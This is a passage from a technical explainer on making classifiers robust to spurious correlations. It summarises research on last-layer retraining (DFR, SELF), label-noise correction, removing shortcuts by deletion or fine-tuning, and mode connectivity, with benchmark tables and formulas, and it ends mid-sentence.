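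Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, froze networks trained on CelebA and fitted new last layers on the original, biased training data. The Group DRO network's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% with its own last layer to 40.7% with the new one, close to the 40.0% of a standard network that was also given a new last layer. When they fitted the new last layers on balanced data instead, all the networks they compared reached about 79% to 84%. A linear classifier could also predict the person's gender from the Group DRO embeddings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for standard training.

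Both kinds of network therefore contain both the core and the spurious feature, and which one the model relies on depends largely on the data used to fit the last layer. Deng and colleagues caution that their results don't cleanly separate the last layer's share of the fault from that of the rest of the network, because they also fitted the layer differently in the balanced and biased tests. The results are still evidence that Group DRO does not remove the spurious feature from the network.

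### Architecture and pretraining matter more

The choice of network makes a larger difference than the choice of training objective. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, with many architectures and kinds of pretraining, and refitted the last layer of every one. Worst-group accuracy after refitting rose almost linearly with the model's average accuracy before it. Each point of average accuracy went with about 3.9 more points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 4.6 on CelebA. The relation was looser before refitting, when many Waterbirds models had worst-group accuracies near 20% despite quite different averages.

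The relationship between average accuracy and the repaired models' performance was weaker for FMOW, a collection of satellite images grouped by world region, and it almost disappeared for chest X-rays. The X-ray task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious feature was the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Average accuracy explained only about a fifth of the variation in the repaired models' performance on this task, and refitting often brought no improvement. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that these models already weighted their features properly. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a useful guide to feature quality on the two standard image benchmarks, but not a reliable one for chest X-rays.

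The experiments showed no qualitative difference between convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and vision transformers, which relate patches of the image to each other. Pretraining, however, mattered a great deal. The next table shows the worst-group results for a ResNet-50 after refitting, grouped by how the network was initialized.

| Data set | Random weights | ImageNet pretraining with labels |
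|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56% | 94% |
| CelebA | 86% | 88% |
| FMOW | 28% | 44% |
| Chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Dataset size probably explains the contrast between the first two rows. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 images, too few to learn good features from scratch, while CelebA has more than 160,000. Compared with pretraining with labels, pretraining without labels gave somewhat lower results on Waterbirds and similar results on CelebA.

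The best result came from ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. With standard training and a new last layer, it reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. The task training contributed little on Waterbirds, where the network reached 94% without any. The larger ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning. Developers working with unusual images, such as microscope slides, may not find a network pretrained on such closely related data.

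### When the core feature is missing

Simplicity bias is the main threat to the assumption that a biased model still contains the features it needs. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data with that feature alone. In the paper's simplest feature, positive values mean one class and negative values the other, so one piece is enough. In a harder feature, the two classes alternate in seven bands along a line, so the boundary needs six pieces.

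Shah and colleagues measured how much a model relies on each feature by shuffling one feature at a time between examples. Their images paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and either half was enough to identify the class. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on the predictions of four standard image networks, while shuffling the digits made their predictions no better than chance. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too difficult to learn from.

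A network may rely on a simple feature even when the core feature is more reliable. In another experiment, the simple feature could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while each of the seven-band features could classify all of them. The networks still relied entirely on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. But their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they must have fitted many of the exceptions individually. Counterexamples in the training data therefore don't guarantee that a network will learn the core feature.

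Shuffling shows only which features a network uses, and a network may contain a feature without using it. Kirichenko and colleagues use this distinction to reconcile their results with those of Shah and colleagues, since a Dominoes network can score 0% on its worst group and still have the core feature in its embeddings. But Shah and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained on a simplified data set, hasn't learned the complex feature after a few training steps. By then, the weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the complex one by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values, and the weights on the complex feature have hardly moved from their random starting values.

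Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for missing features directly by trying to decode them from networks trained on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. Even before training, the networks' random weights preserved some information about these features. Colour was easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, training made colour almost perfectly decodable, but at two of the layers they examined, it made shape harder to decode than in the untrained network. Training had thus removed some of the information about a useful feature.

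Their second experiment is more troubling for repairs, because the correlation wasn't perfect. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros with two features. The easy feature could be computed with a linear rule. The hard one required an exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when two values differ and can't be computed by adding up separate contributions. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy one even when it matched only 80% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen could decode the hard feature reliably only from networks that were using it, and more flexible, non-linear decoders did little better.

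This seems to contradict the finding that core features survive whenever the correlation is below 100%, but differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy. In Dominoes, the core feature always gave the right label, so it was correct on every example where the shortcut failed. In the bit strings, the core feature was wrong a tenth of the time, and there were only 256 training examples. Real data will often fall between these two cases, since labels contain errors and some core features are ambiguous.

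Recent theory has begun to explain which feature wins. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of training, the network learns the spurious feature faster at the start whenever

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At 95% agreement, it has to be about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. Being learned later doesn't mean never being learned, however. If the shortcut fails on some examples, they continue to produce a loss that the core feature could reduce. With a perfect correlation, there are no such examples.

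*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network where the core feature is an XOR and the spurious feature is linear. The spurious feature competes with the core feature and eventually suppresses it, and it inevitably dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible. The paper also notes that last-layer retraining assumes standard training learns both features, which theory has not yet justified.

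The training algorithm also affects how easily features can be decoded from a model. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two common algorithms, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. On artificial data with a complex core feature and a simple spurious one, the core feature was easier to decode after training with Adam than with SGD, and the spurious feature was harder to decode. A repair that takes little compute may therefore work on one network but not on another with the same architecture and training data.

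### Testing a model before choosing a remedy

Someone with a faulty model doesn't have to guess which case applies. The decoding test needs the model's weights and a set of labelled examples that includes the minority groups, but no further training of the network:

1. Collect held-out examples with equal numbers from each group, and split them into two parts.
2. Run them through the frozen network and save the embeddings from just before the last layer.
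3. Fit a logistic regression on the first part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on each group in the second part.

If the fitted regression's worst-group accuracy is high enough for the intended use, the network contains the features it needs. For the repair, it doesn't matter whether those features came from pretraining, the biased data or a chance overlap with another task. The regression can also replace the network's last layer, so a successful test provides a candidate repair.

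A poor result may be the fault of the logistic regression rather than a missing feature. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted 2,048 weights with only about 500 balanced Waterbirds images, and a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%. It is therefore worth trying several penalty strengths, and more examples if they exist, before concluding that the feature is missing. If a group has no examples, as with malignant lesions beside a coloured patch, someone has to find or make some first.

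If the core feature can't be decoded from the network's last layer, an earlier layer may still contain it. In one of the architectures that Hermann and Lampinen studied, features that the task didn't require were easiest to decode from the last convolutional layer and became harder to decode in each layer after it. If an earlier layer does contain the core feature, retraining the layers after it may be enough. If no layer does, the network has to learn the feature from training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

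## How far does retraining only the last layer go?

The logistic regression that tests for core features can also serve as the model's new last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues call this repair Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), because it keeps every feature the network has learned and changes only how much each one counts. On the standard benchmarks, its worst-group accuracy roughly matches that of Group DRO. It needs group labels only for a held-out set of examples not used in the main training. Later variants need fewer labels, but recent experiments suggest that they work for much the same reason as DFR, which is that they train the last layer on data with better-balanced groups.

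### The procedure

DFR starts from a network that has already gone through standard training and a held-out set with group labels. On the benchmarks, Kirichenko and colleagues use the validation set. The repair then takes five steps:

1. Freeze the network and discard its last layer.
2. Run every held-out example through the network once and save the embeddings, rescaled so that each value has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
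3. Keep all the examples from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to these examples.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

With two classes, written as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, step 4 looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\lVert w \rVert_1 + C\sum_i \log\!\Big(1 + \exp\!\big(-y_i\,(w \cdot e(x_i) + b)\big)\Big)$$

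Here $e(x_i)$ is the embedding of example $i$ and $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps when there are far more weights than examples, as on Waterbirds.

The only setting to tune is $C$, which sets the weight of the loss relative to the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values between 0.01 and 1. For each value, they fitted on half of the validation set and measured worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted on the whole set with the best value.

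Averaging helps because each draw leaves out most of the examples from the large groups, and ten draws together use more of them. On CelebA, a single fit reached a worst-group accuracy of about 85%, and the average of three reached 88.6%. The average of several linear layers is one linear layer, so the repaired model is no larger or slower than the original.

### A worked example with two features

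Suppose a network passes only two values to its last layer. The first, $c$, is +1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's. The second, $s$, is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The faulty last layer gives $c$ a weight of 1 and $s$ a weight of 1.5, and it predicts "waterbird" when the weighted sum is positive.

| Image | $c$ | $s$ | Score with weights 1 and 1.5 | Score with weights 1 and 0 |
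|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | +2.5 | +1 |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |

The faulty layer misclassifies both minority groups. Its logistic loss is 0.08 on each majority example and 0.97 on each minority example. If 95% of the examples belong to the majority groups, the average loss is 0.12. Setting the background weight to zero would raise the average loss to 0.31, so training on these data favors keeping that weight.

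On balanced data, half of the examples belong to the minority groups, and the same faulty weights give an average loss of 0.53. Setting the background weight to zero now lowers the loss to 0.31. Zero is the best background weight here, whatever the weight on the shape, so refitting moves it to zero. In this example the shape always predicts the label correctly, so its weight grows until the penalty stops it.

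The penalty and the averaging matter in a real network because the background affects many of the 2,048 values, often ones the bird also affects, and a few hundred examples give only a rough estimate of the best weights.

### Results on the benchmarks

The table shows Kirichenko and colleagues' measurements before and after the repair, with the Group DRO results they list for comparison. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

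| Benchmark | Standard training | After DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% / 74.9% | 94.2% / 92.9% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.3% / 46.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 65.9% | 82.1% / 74.7% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% / 55.6% | 87.2% / 70.1% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rises on all four benchmarks, by 41 points on CelebA and by about 9 on MultiNLI. DFR and Group DRO are within two points of each other except on MultiNLI, where Group DRO is three points ahead. Kirichenko and colleagues give error margins for their own results but not for Group DRO, so they probably took the Group DRO figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning the method under the same conditions.

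Average accuracy falls on every benchmark. On Waterbirds it drops by 3.9 points, which triples the error rate from 1.9% to 5.8%. On CelebA the error rate nearly doubles. Another table in the same paper lists the repaired CelebA model's average accuracy as 89.6% rather than 91.3%, with the same worst-group accuracy. Blond men make up less than 1% of the CelebA training data, so a gain of 41 points for them adds less than half a point to the average, while the model loses some accuracy on everyone else.

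These averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature usually gives the right answer. With other weights, the repair can raise the average. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) reports a rise in average accuracy from 90.2% to 94.9% on Waterbirds, apparently because it uses a plain average over the test set, which is balanced between backgrounds. Whether DFR lowers accuracy therefore depends on how often the correlation holds in the data the model is used on.

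DFR needs far less labelling than Group DRO, but the validation sets still contain 1,199 images for Waterbirds, 19,867 for CelebA and 82,462 sentence pairs for MultiNLI. A developer wouldn't have to label all of these by group. In the CelebA validation set, a developer who already has the hair colours can find the 182 blond men by checking only the 3,056 blond people, and can then take a few hundred of the others.

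A developer with the same labels could instead retrain the whole network. Spread Spurious Attribute (Nam et al., 2022) uses the labelled validation set to train a model that predicts the training set's missing group labels, then trains the full network with a worst-group objective. Its worst-group accuracy was 1.5 points higher than DFR's on CelebA and 1.9 higher on MultiNLI, but 3.9 lower on Waterbirds and about the same on CivilComments. Full retraining therefore had no consistent advantage over DFR when both methods had the same information.

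Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to make an ImageNet model less dependent on backgrounds. They refitted its last layer to recognise nine broad classes, using images in which the objects appeared on backgrounds from other photographs. When they then changed the background behind the test objects, the prediction stayed the same in 92.4% of cases, compared with 87.5% for a last layer fitted on ordinary images. On images that combined objects and backgrounds at random, the share of predictions that matched the background instead of the object fell from 14.8% to 11.2%. The repaired model thus still followed the background about three-quarters as often as before. (Refitting also made an ImageNet model rely more on shape and less on texture, but by less than full retraining did.)

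### What the result depends on

The examples for the last layer should be new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the data, and measured these worst-group accuracies:

| Main training | Balanced data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | From the same training set | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
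| Full training set | From the validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Training set without minority groups | From the training set, including minority groups | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

Reusing training examples lowers the score by 3 to 12 points, and on CivilComments it removes most of the benefit. This happens because the network has already fitted the minority examples in the training set, so their embeddings differ from those of new examples in the same group. A last layer that works on the fitted examples may not work on new ones. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the Waterbirds embeddings and found this shift in the first arrangement but not in the other two.

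In the third arrangement, the network has not seen the training set's minority examples before the last layer is retrained on them. This works well without extra data, but it requires training the network again. For repairing a finished model, new minority examples are a better choice than those already used in training.

The quality of the original last layer matters much less. Kirichenko and colleagues trained Waterbirds models with eight combinations of settings. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before they retrained the last layer and from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards, and the model that started lowest reached 88.0%.

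The evidence is mixed on whether it is better to cut the groups to equal size or to keep every example and draw from each group equally often. When Kirichenko and colleagues kept every example in the CelebA validation set, worst-group accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 88.3% for DFR, which cuts the groups to equal size. LaBonte and colleagues found hardly any difference on CelebA (87.0% and 88.1%), and on the two text benchmarks drawing equally often was about 2.5 points better. The two papers trained the layer differently, which may explain the disagreement. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) also reports better results on CelebA from discarding examples. Cutting the groups to equal size seems safer when the smallest group is very rare, as long as enough examples remain.

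### Variants that need fewer labels

DFR requires a group label for each example, and these labels are often unavailable. The simplest alternative is class-balanced last-layer retraining, in which the developer balances only the classes the model predicts. This can also bring the groups closer together in size. In the CelebA validation set, blond men make up 0.9% of the images. Balancing the classes so that half the examples are blond raises their share to about 3%, still far below the 25% they would have under DFR.

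A partly balanced reweighting set can provide much of the benefit, however. LaBonte and colleagues started from a balanced set and replaced part of the worst group with other examples of the same class, keeping the total constant. For CelebA, the set that kept 25% of its blond men had 23 of them, 161 blond women and 92 people in each non-blond group. Across the four benchmarks, sets that kept 25% of the worst group achieved, on average, 67% of the fully balanced set's gain over standard training.

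Automatic feature reweighting, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the held-out examples in their original proportions but gives more weight to those on which the model does badly. As Hill and colleagues describe it, the weight of example $i$ is

$$\omega_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma \hat{p}_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \beta_{y_j}\exp(-\gamma \hat{p}_j)}$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the original model gives to the correct class, $\beta_{y}$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$, $M$ is the number of held-out examples and $\gamma$ is a setting of zero or more. Suppose $\gamma$ is 5. A waterbird on land to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 of being a waterbird then counts about 70 times as much as a waterbird on water with a probability of 0.95. If $\gamma$ is zero, the formula gives every class the same total weight and ignores the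 model's errors.

The method uses the same clue as Just Train Twice, but without dividing the examples into mistakes and correct answers or training a second network. It needs held-out data, because a finished model makes too few errors on its training examples. A developer also has to choose $\gamma$, and the obvious way is to measure worst-group accuracy on a small set with group labels.

LaBonte and colleagues propose selective last-layer fine-tuning (SELF), which chooses a small number of held-out examples before anyone labels them. It compares the outputs of the finished model $f$ with those of a second model $g$, and selects the $n$ examples on which they differ most:

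$$D = \underset{S \subseteq X,\; |S| = n}{\arg\max} \sum_{x \in S} c\big(f(x), g(x)\big)$$

Here $X$ is the held-out set and $c$ measures the difference. In the version that did best overall, $g$ is an early checkpoint of the same model and $c$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the finished model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.79 when the checkpoint gives it 0.3 and 0.01 when the checkpoint gives it 0.85.

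Someone then labels the selected examples by class, and training continues from the existing last layer instead of starting a new one, to reduce the risk of overfitting such a small set. The method used as few as 20 class labels and always less than 3% of those in the held-out set. It still relied on a separate set with group labels to choose its settings.

LaBonte and colleagues compared these methods on worst-group accuracy, using half of each validation set to retrain the last layer. Their CivilComments figures come from a four-group version of the benchmark, so they aren't comparable with the 70.1% above.

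| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced standard training | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last-layer retraining without balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF with random examples | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| SELF with an early checkpoint | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
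| DFR (their version) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Class-balanced retraining nearly matches DFR on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The Waterbirds result is less impressive because the backgrounds in that validation set are already balanced within each class, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On MultiNLI, the classes are already balanced, so class balancing changes nothing.

SELF closes most of the remaining gap on CelebA and MultiNLI, but not all of the gain comes from its selection rule. With randomly chosen examples, the same fine-tuning procedure reached 80.2% on CelebA, 6.5 points more than class-balanced retraining and 3.7 points less than the full method. The random results varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 6.4 points), so they give only a rough estimate of how much selection adds on CelebA. Selection clearly helped on MultiNLI, by nearly six points.

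LaBonte and colleagues also tested SELF with the examples that the finished model got most wrong. This worked better on MultiNLI (72.2%) but failed on CivilComments (62.7%). Using the mistakes of an early checkpoint instead also gave a low result on CivilComments (65.8%). One reason may be that worst-group accuracy falls during training on this benchmark, so the early checkpoint is less biased than the finished model. Its mistakes then don't identify minority examples well, whereas disagreements between the two models help identify them whichever model relies more on the spurious feature. LaBonte and colleagues prove in a simplified linear model that such disagreements are larger on minority examples.

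### When the class labels are wrong

Methods that look for mistakes have trouble with wrong labels, because a model that gives the right answer to a mislabelled example appears to have made a mistake. Suppose a held-out set has 950 majority examples, all of which the model classifies correctly, and 50 minority examples, of which it gets half wrong. If every label is correct, the model appears to make 25 mistakes, all on minority examples. If a tenth of all labels are wrong, it appears to make about 120, and 95 of them are on mislabelled majority examples. Keeping only the examples with the highest loss makes the problem worse, because the model is often most confident on the mislabelled majority examples.

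Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, correct the labels before the selection starts:

1. Compute the embedding of each held-out example with the frozen network.
2. Find the $k$ other examples whose embeddings are closest to it.
3. Replace its label with the label that most of these neighbours have.
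4. Run SELF, or a similar method, with the corrected labels.

Correcting labels by a vote among neighbours works when examples of the same class lie close together in the embeddings. If all the neighbours belong to the same class and each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, a vote of five neighbours is wrong about 6% of the time and a vote of eleven about 1%. Noisier labels therefore require more neighbours. In a test with 20% wrong labels, one round of voting corrected most of them on Waterbirds and CelebA.

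The correction worked less well on coloured digits, where using too many neighbours or rounds reduced accuracy. Stromberg and colleagues think that some small clusters in this dataset lie next to examples of the opposite class, so wrong labels spread more easily than right ones. This is worrying because minority examples may well form such clusters. If a waterbird on land has an embedding close to those of landbirds on land, the vote could mislabel it, and the repair would lose an example it needs. Stromberg and colleagues also assume that the original network learned from clean labels and that every class has the same rate of errors, although they cite evidence that embeddings are fairly robust to noise.

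The same vote is less suited to repairing wrong group labels, because standard training pulls examples of one class together but includes nothing to group images that share a background.

### The "free lunch" claim

LaBonte and colleagues also made a more surprising claim, that last-layer retraining can help with no new data, no group labels and no better balance between the groups. They split the ordinary training set at random, used most of it for class-balanced standard training, and kept the rest for class-balanced last-layer retraining. Both parts have the same imbalance between groups. They compared this with class-balanced standard training on the whole set:

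| Benchmark | Standard training on all the data | Training on a split, then retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 77.4% |
| CelebA | 66.3% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 60.2% | 77.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.4% | 63.0% |

Worst-group accuracy rose on three of the four benchmarks, and LaBonte and colleagues called this a "free lunch". The right-hand column shows the best of four splits, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. They suggested that the method fails on MultiNLI because standard training there still benefits from more data, so holding some out lowers accuracy. They couldn't explain the gains, since a last layer fitted on equally biased data should rely on the spurious feature just as much.

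Hill and colleagues, including two of the researchers who had made the claim, tried to explain it, starting with neural collapse, in which continued training draws the embeddings of a class's training examples towards their average. Majority examples dominate that average, so collapse could produce a biased last layer. The embeddings of held-out examples don't collapse in this way, so retraining the last layer on them might produce the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Under some conditions, that boundary is also the best one for the worst group.

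To test the first part, they measured how far the embeddings had collapsed:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

In this formula $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes how much embeddings vary within a class, $\Sigma_B$ describes how far apart the class averages are, and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. The value approaches zero as the classes collapse. On all four benchmarks it fell early in training, then stayed roughly constant even after more than three times the usual number of steps. The values for training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other, so there was no sharp difference that last-layer retraining could use.

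The margin didn't explain the gains either. After ten times the usual number of steps, the new last layer still hadn't reached the widest-margin boundary. A group's smallest margin also didn't predict its test accuracy well, with correlations below 0.3 on Waterbirds, around 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments. Each correlation comes from only three runs, so the exact values mean little, but they don't support the theory.

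### What the balance of the held-out set explains

Hill and colleagues then made the minority groups 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% as large as the majority groups, setting this ratio separately for the main training set and the held-out set. They kept the classes balanced and the amount of data in each stage constant. To make the comparison fair, they gave standard training all the data, including the part held out for last-layer retraining.

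Last-layer retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. It made the model worse when the held-out set was less balanced, and brought no significant gain when the two sets were equally imbalanced. Its worst-group accuracy was also close to that of standard training on a training set with the same balance as the held-out set. The correlation between the two methods' accuracies was at least 0.99 on CivilComments and about 0.9 or higher on Waterbirds. It was weaker on MultiNLI and uneven on CelebA, where it was 0.35 in one of the five conditions. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern on the two image benchmarks with a vision transformer in place of the ResNet-50.

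Equally sized groups aren't always best, though. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite earlier work that found the best mixture for this benchmark contains more majority than minority examples.

On the benchmarks in their usual proportions, without class balancing, retraining the last layer on equally imbalanced data either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of standard training. This contradicts the broad reading of the "free lunch", that holding back some data is enough to make a model more robust.

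The earlier gains on CelebA and CivilComments came largely from a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes in standard training by drawing from the rarer class more often, which can make worst-group accuracy collapse on these two benchmarks as training goes on. Fitting a single linear layer on frozen features doesn't have this problem, so the retrained models recovered roughly what well-tuned class balancing would have achieved in the main training. There was already some sign of this in the 2023 paper, where class-balanced training with early stopping reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on CivilComments, slightly above the 77.9% of the "free lunch" model. However, the early stopping relied on group labels, which the "free lunch" model didn't use.

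Hill and colleagues found a few combinations of class-balancing methods in which last-layer retraining beat every version of standard training by at least one standard deviation. They suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set may matter as well as the balance. With so many combinations and only three runs of each, some of these exceptions could also be due to chance.

If the main training handled a class imbalance badly, refitting the last layer on class-balanced data can still undo much of the damage without another full training run. If the classes were already balanced, as on MultiNLI, there is little reason to expect a gain from refitting on data with the same mixture of groups. Automatic feature reweighting and SELF avoid this limit by giving examples that are probably from minority groups more influence on the fit. Hill and colleagues conclude that DFR, which balances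 the groups exactly, probably sets the upper limit for last-layer methods without group labels.

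## Does fine-tuning more of the network help?

Refitting the last layer can't help if the core feature is missing from the embeddings, or too entangled with the background for a linear layer to separate. Developers then have to change some of the weights in earlier layers, usually by fine-tuning them on a small corrected data set.

Fine-tuning more of the network can teach it a feature it lacks. But a ResNet-50 has more than 20 million weights below its last layer, and the corrected set may contain only a few hundred images. The network can memorise those images, or fine-tuning can damage features that already worked. The network can also do well on the corrected data while still relying on the spurious feature, which is harder to notice than the other two problems.

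### Deleting the misleading examples

One simple repair is to delete the examples that taught the model the shortcut and continue training. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested this in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, using handwritten digits, pictures of clothes and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In each data set, they chose a target class and added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or random noise, to at most 100 of its training images. With so few misleading images in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000, the repair should have been easy.

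To measure what a network had learned, they added the pattern to test images and recorded how its predictions changed. The spurious score is the share of test images $x$ for which

$$f_c(x + \text{pattern}) - f_c(x) > \epsilon$$

where $f_c$ is the probability that the network gives to the target class and $\epsilon$ is one divided by the number of classes, here 0.1. Suppose the target class is "zero" and the image shows a 7. If the pattern raises the probability of "zero" from 2% to 15%, the image counts towards the score. If it raises the probability only to 9%, the image doesn't count.

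With the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered images were enough to raise the score significantly. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. The effect also occurred with natural scenery. When a setting such as autumn appeared in training with only one class, ten photographs of that setting significantly affected the predictions in five of nine trials.

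Yang and colleagues then tried to remove the strongest noise pattern from networks trained with 3 to 100 altered images. In one attempt, they deleted those images and trained for another 70 epochs, as long as the original training. In the other, they used an influence function, which estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted examples. In its standard form, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta + \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \sum_{i \in D} \nabla \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

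where $D$ is the set of deleted examples, $n$ is the original number of training examples, $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Neither method worked. On all three data sets, the spurious scores stayed close to their original values.

A likely reason is that the remaining data never penalise the shortcut. Take a linear model with the score $w_c c + w_s s$, where $c$ is the core feature and $s$ is 1 if the pattern is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient for $w_s$ is proportional to $s$, so once every image with the pattern is removed, training doesn't change $w_s$. Weights in a real network respond to many features, so they will move somewhat, but the loss still doesn't penalise reliance on the pattern. The influence function has a related weakness, because it sums gradients that are close to zero for examples the network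 already fits.

The learning rate may also have mattered. By the end of the original training, it had fallen to a thousandth of its starting value, and if fine-tuning continued at that rate, the network could hardly have changed. Yang and colleagues lowered the spurious score by penalising large weights or adding noise to the images during the original training, but neither method completely prevented the networks from learning the pattern.

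### Testing whether fine-tuning has changed the model

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, found the same problem with shortcuts that were much more common in the training data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 after adding a small box, positioned according to the class, to 60% to 90% of the images. They then fine-tuned each network on 2,500 images without boxes. The table shows test accuracy for networks originally trained with boxes in 80% of the images.

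| Repair | No box | Box in the usual place | Box in a random place | Box kept, picture swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, low learning rate | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 65.1% | 81.8% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box, so a network that ignored the box would score about 10%. The network fine-tuned at a low learning rate scored 69.9% on images without boxes, about as well as any of the others, but its answers matched the box in 90.9% of cases where the box and the picture disagreed. Testing only on images without boxes would have made the repair look successful.

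The last-layer retraining result is not strong evidence against Deep Feature Reweighting. The repair set here contained no boxes, so the network could not learn from it that a box can indicate the wrong class. It could learn this from a group-balanced set, because half of the images in such a set contradict the shortcut.

Lubana and colleagues propose a test of whether fine-tuning has changed which features a model uses. They mix the old weights with the new ones in varying proportions $t$ between 0 and 1:

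$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + t\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

The two solutions are linearly connected if the loss along the line between them never rises above the weighted average of the losses at its ends. Any rise above this average is called a barrier. Before checking for barriers, the researchers reorder the hidden units so that the two networks match, because networks can compute the same function with their units in different orders.

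They conjecture that a barrier means the models rely on different features, and they prove this for a small network on simplified data. Their experiments fit the conjecture. After fine-tuning at low or medium learning rates, the networks usually remained linearly connected to their old weights and still responded to the box. At a high learning rate, a barrier appeared and the networks no longer responded to the box. Networks trained on data where the box always indicated the class were an exception. They had learned nothing useful about the pictures, so even fine-tuning at a low rate forced them to learn something new.

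Raising the learning rate is not a satisfactory repair by itself. Citing earlier work, Lubana and colleagues warn that it is likely to distort the features the model has already learned, and fine-tuning may then need about as much data as training from scratch.

The test also works in only one direction, since the absence of a barrier doesn't prove that the model still uses the shortcut. When only the last layer is retrained, the logistic loss is a convex function of that layer's weights, so there is never a barrier between the old layer and the new one, however much the model's reliance on the background has changed.

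### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

The last row of the table comes from a method that creates such a barrier deliberately. Connectivity-based fine-tuning minimises the sum of three terms:

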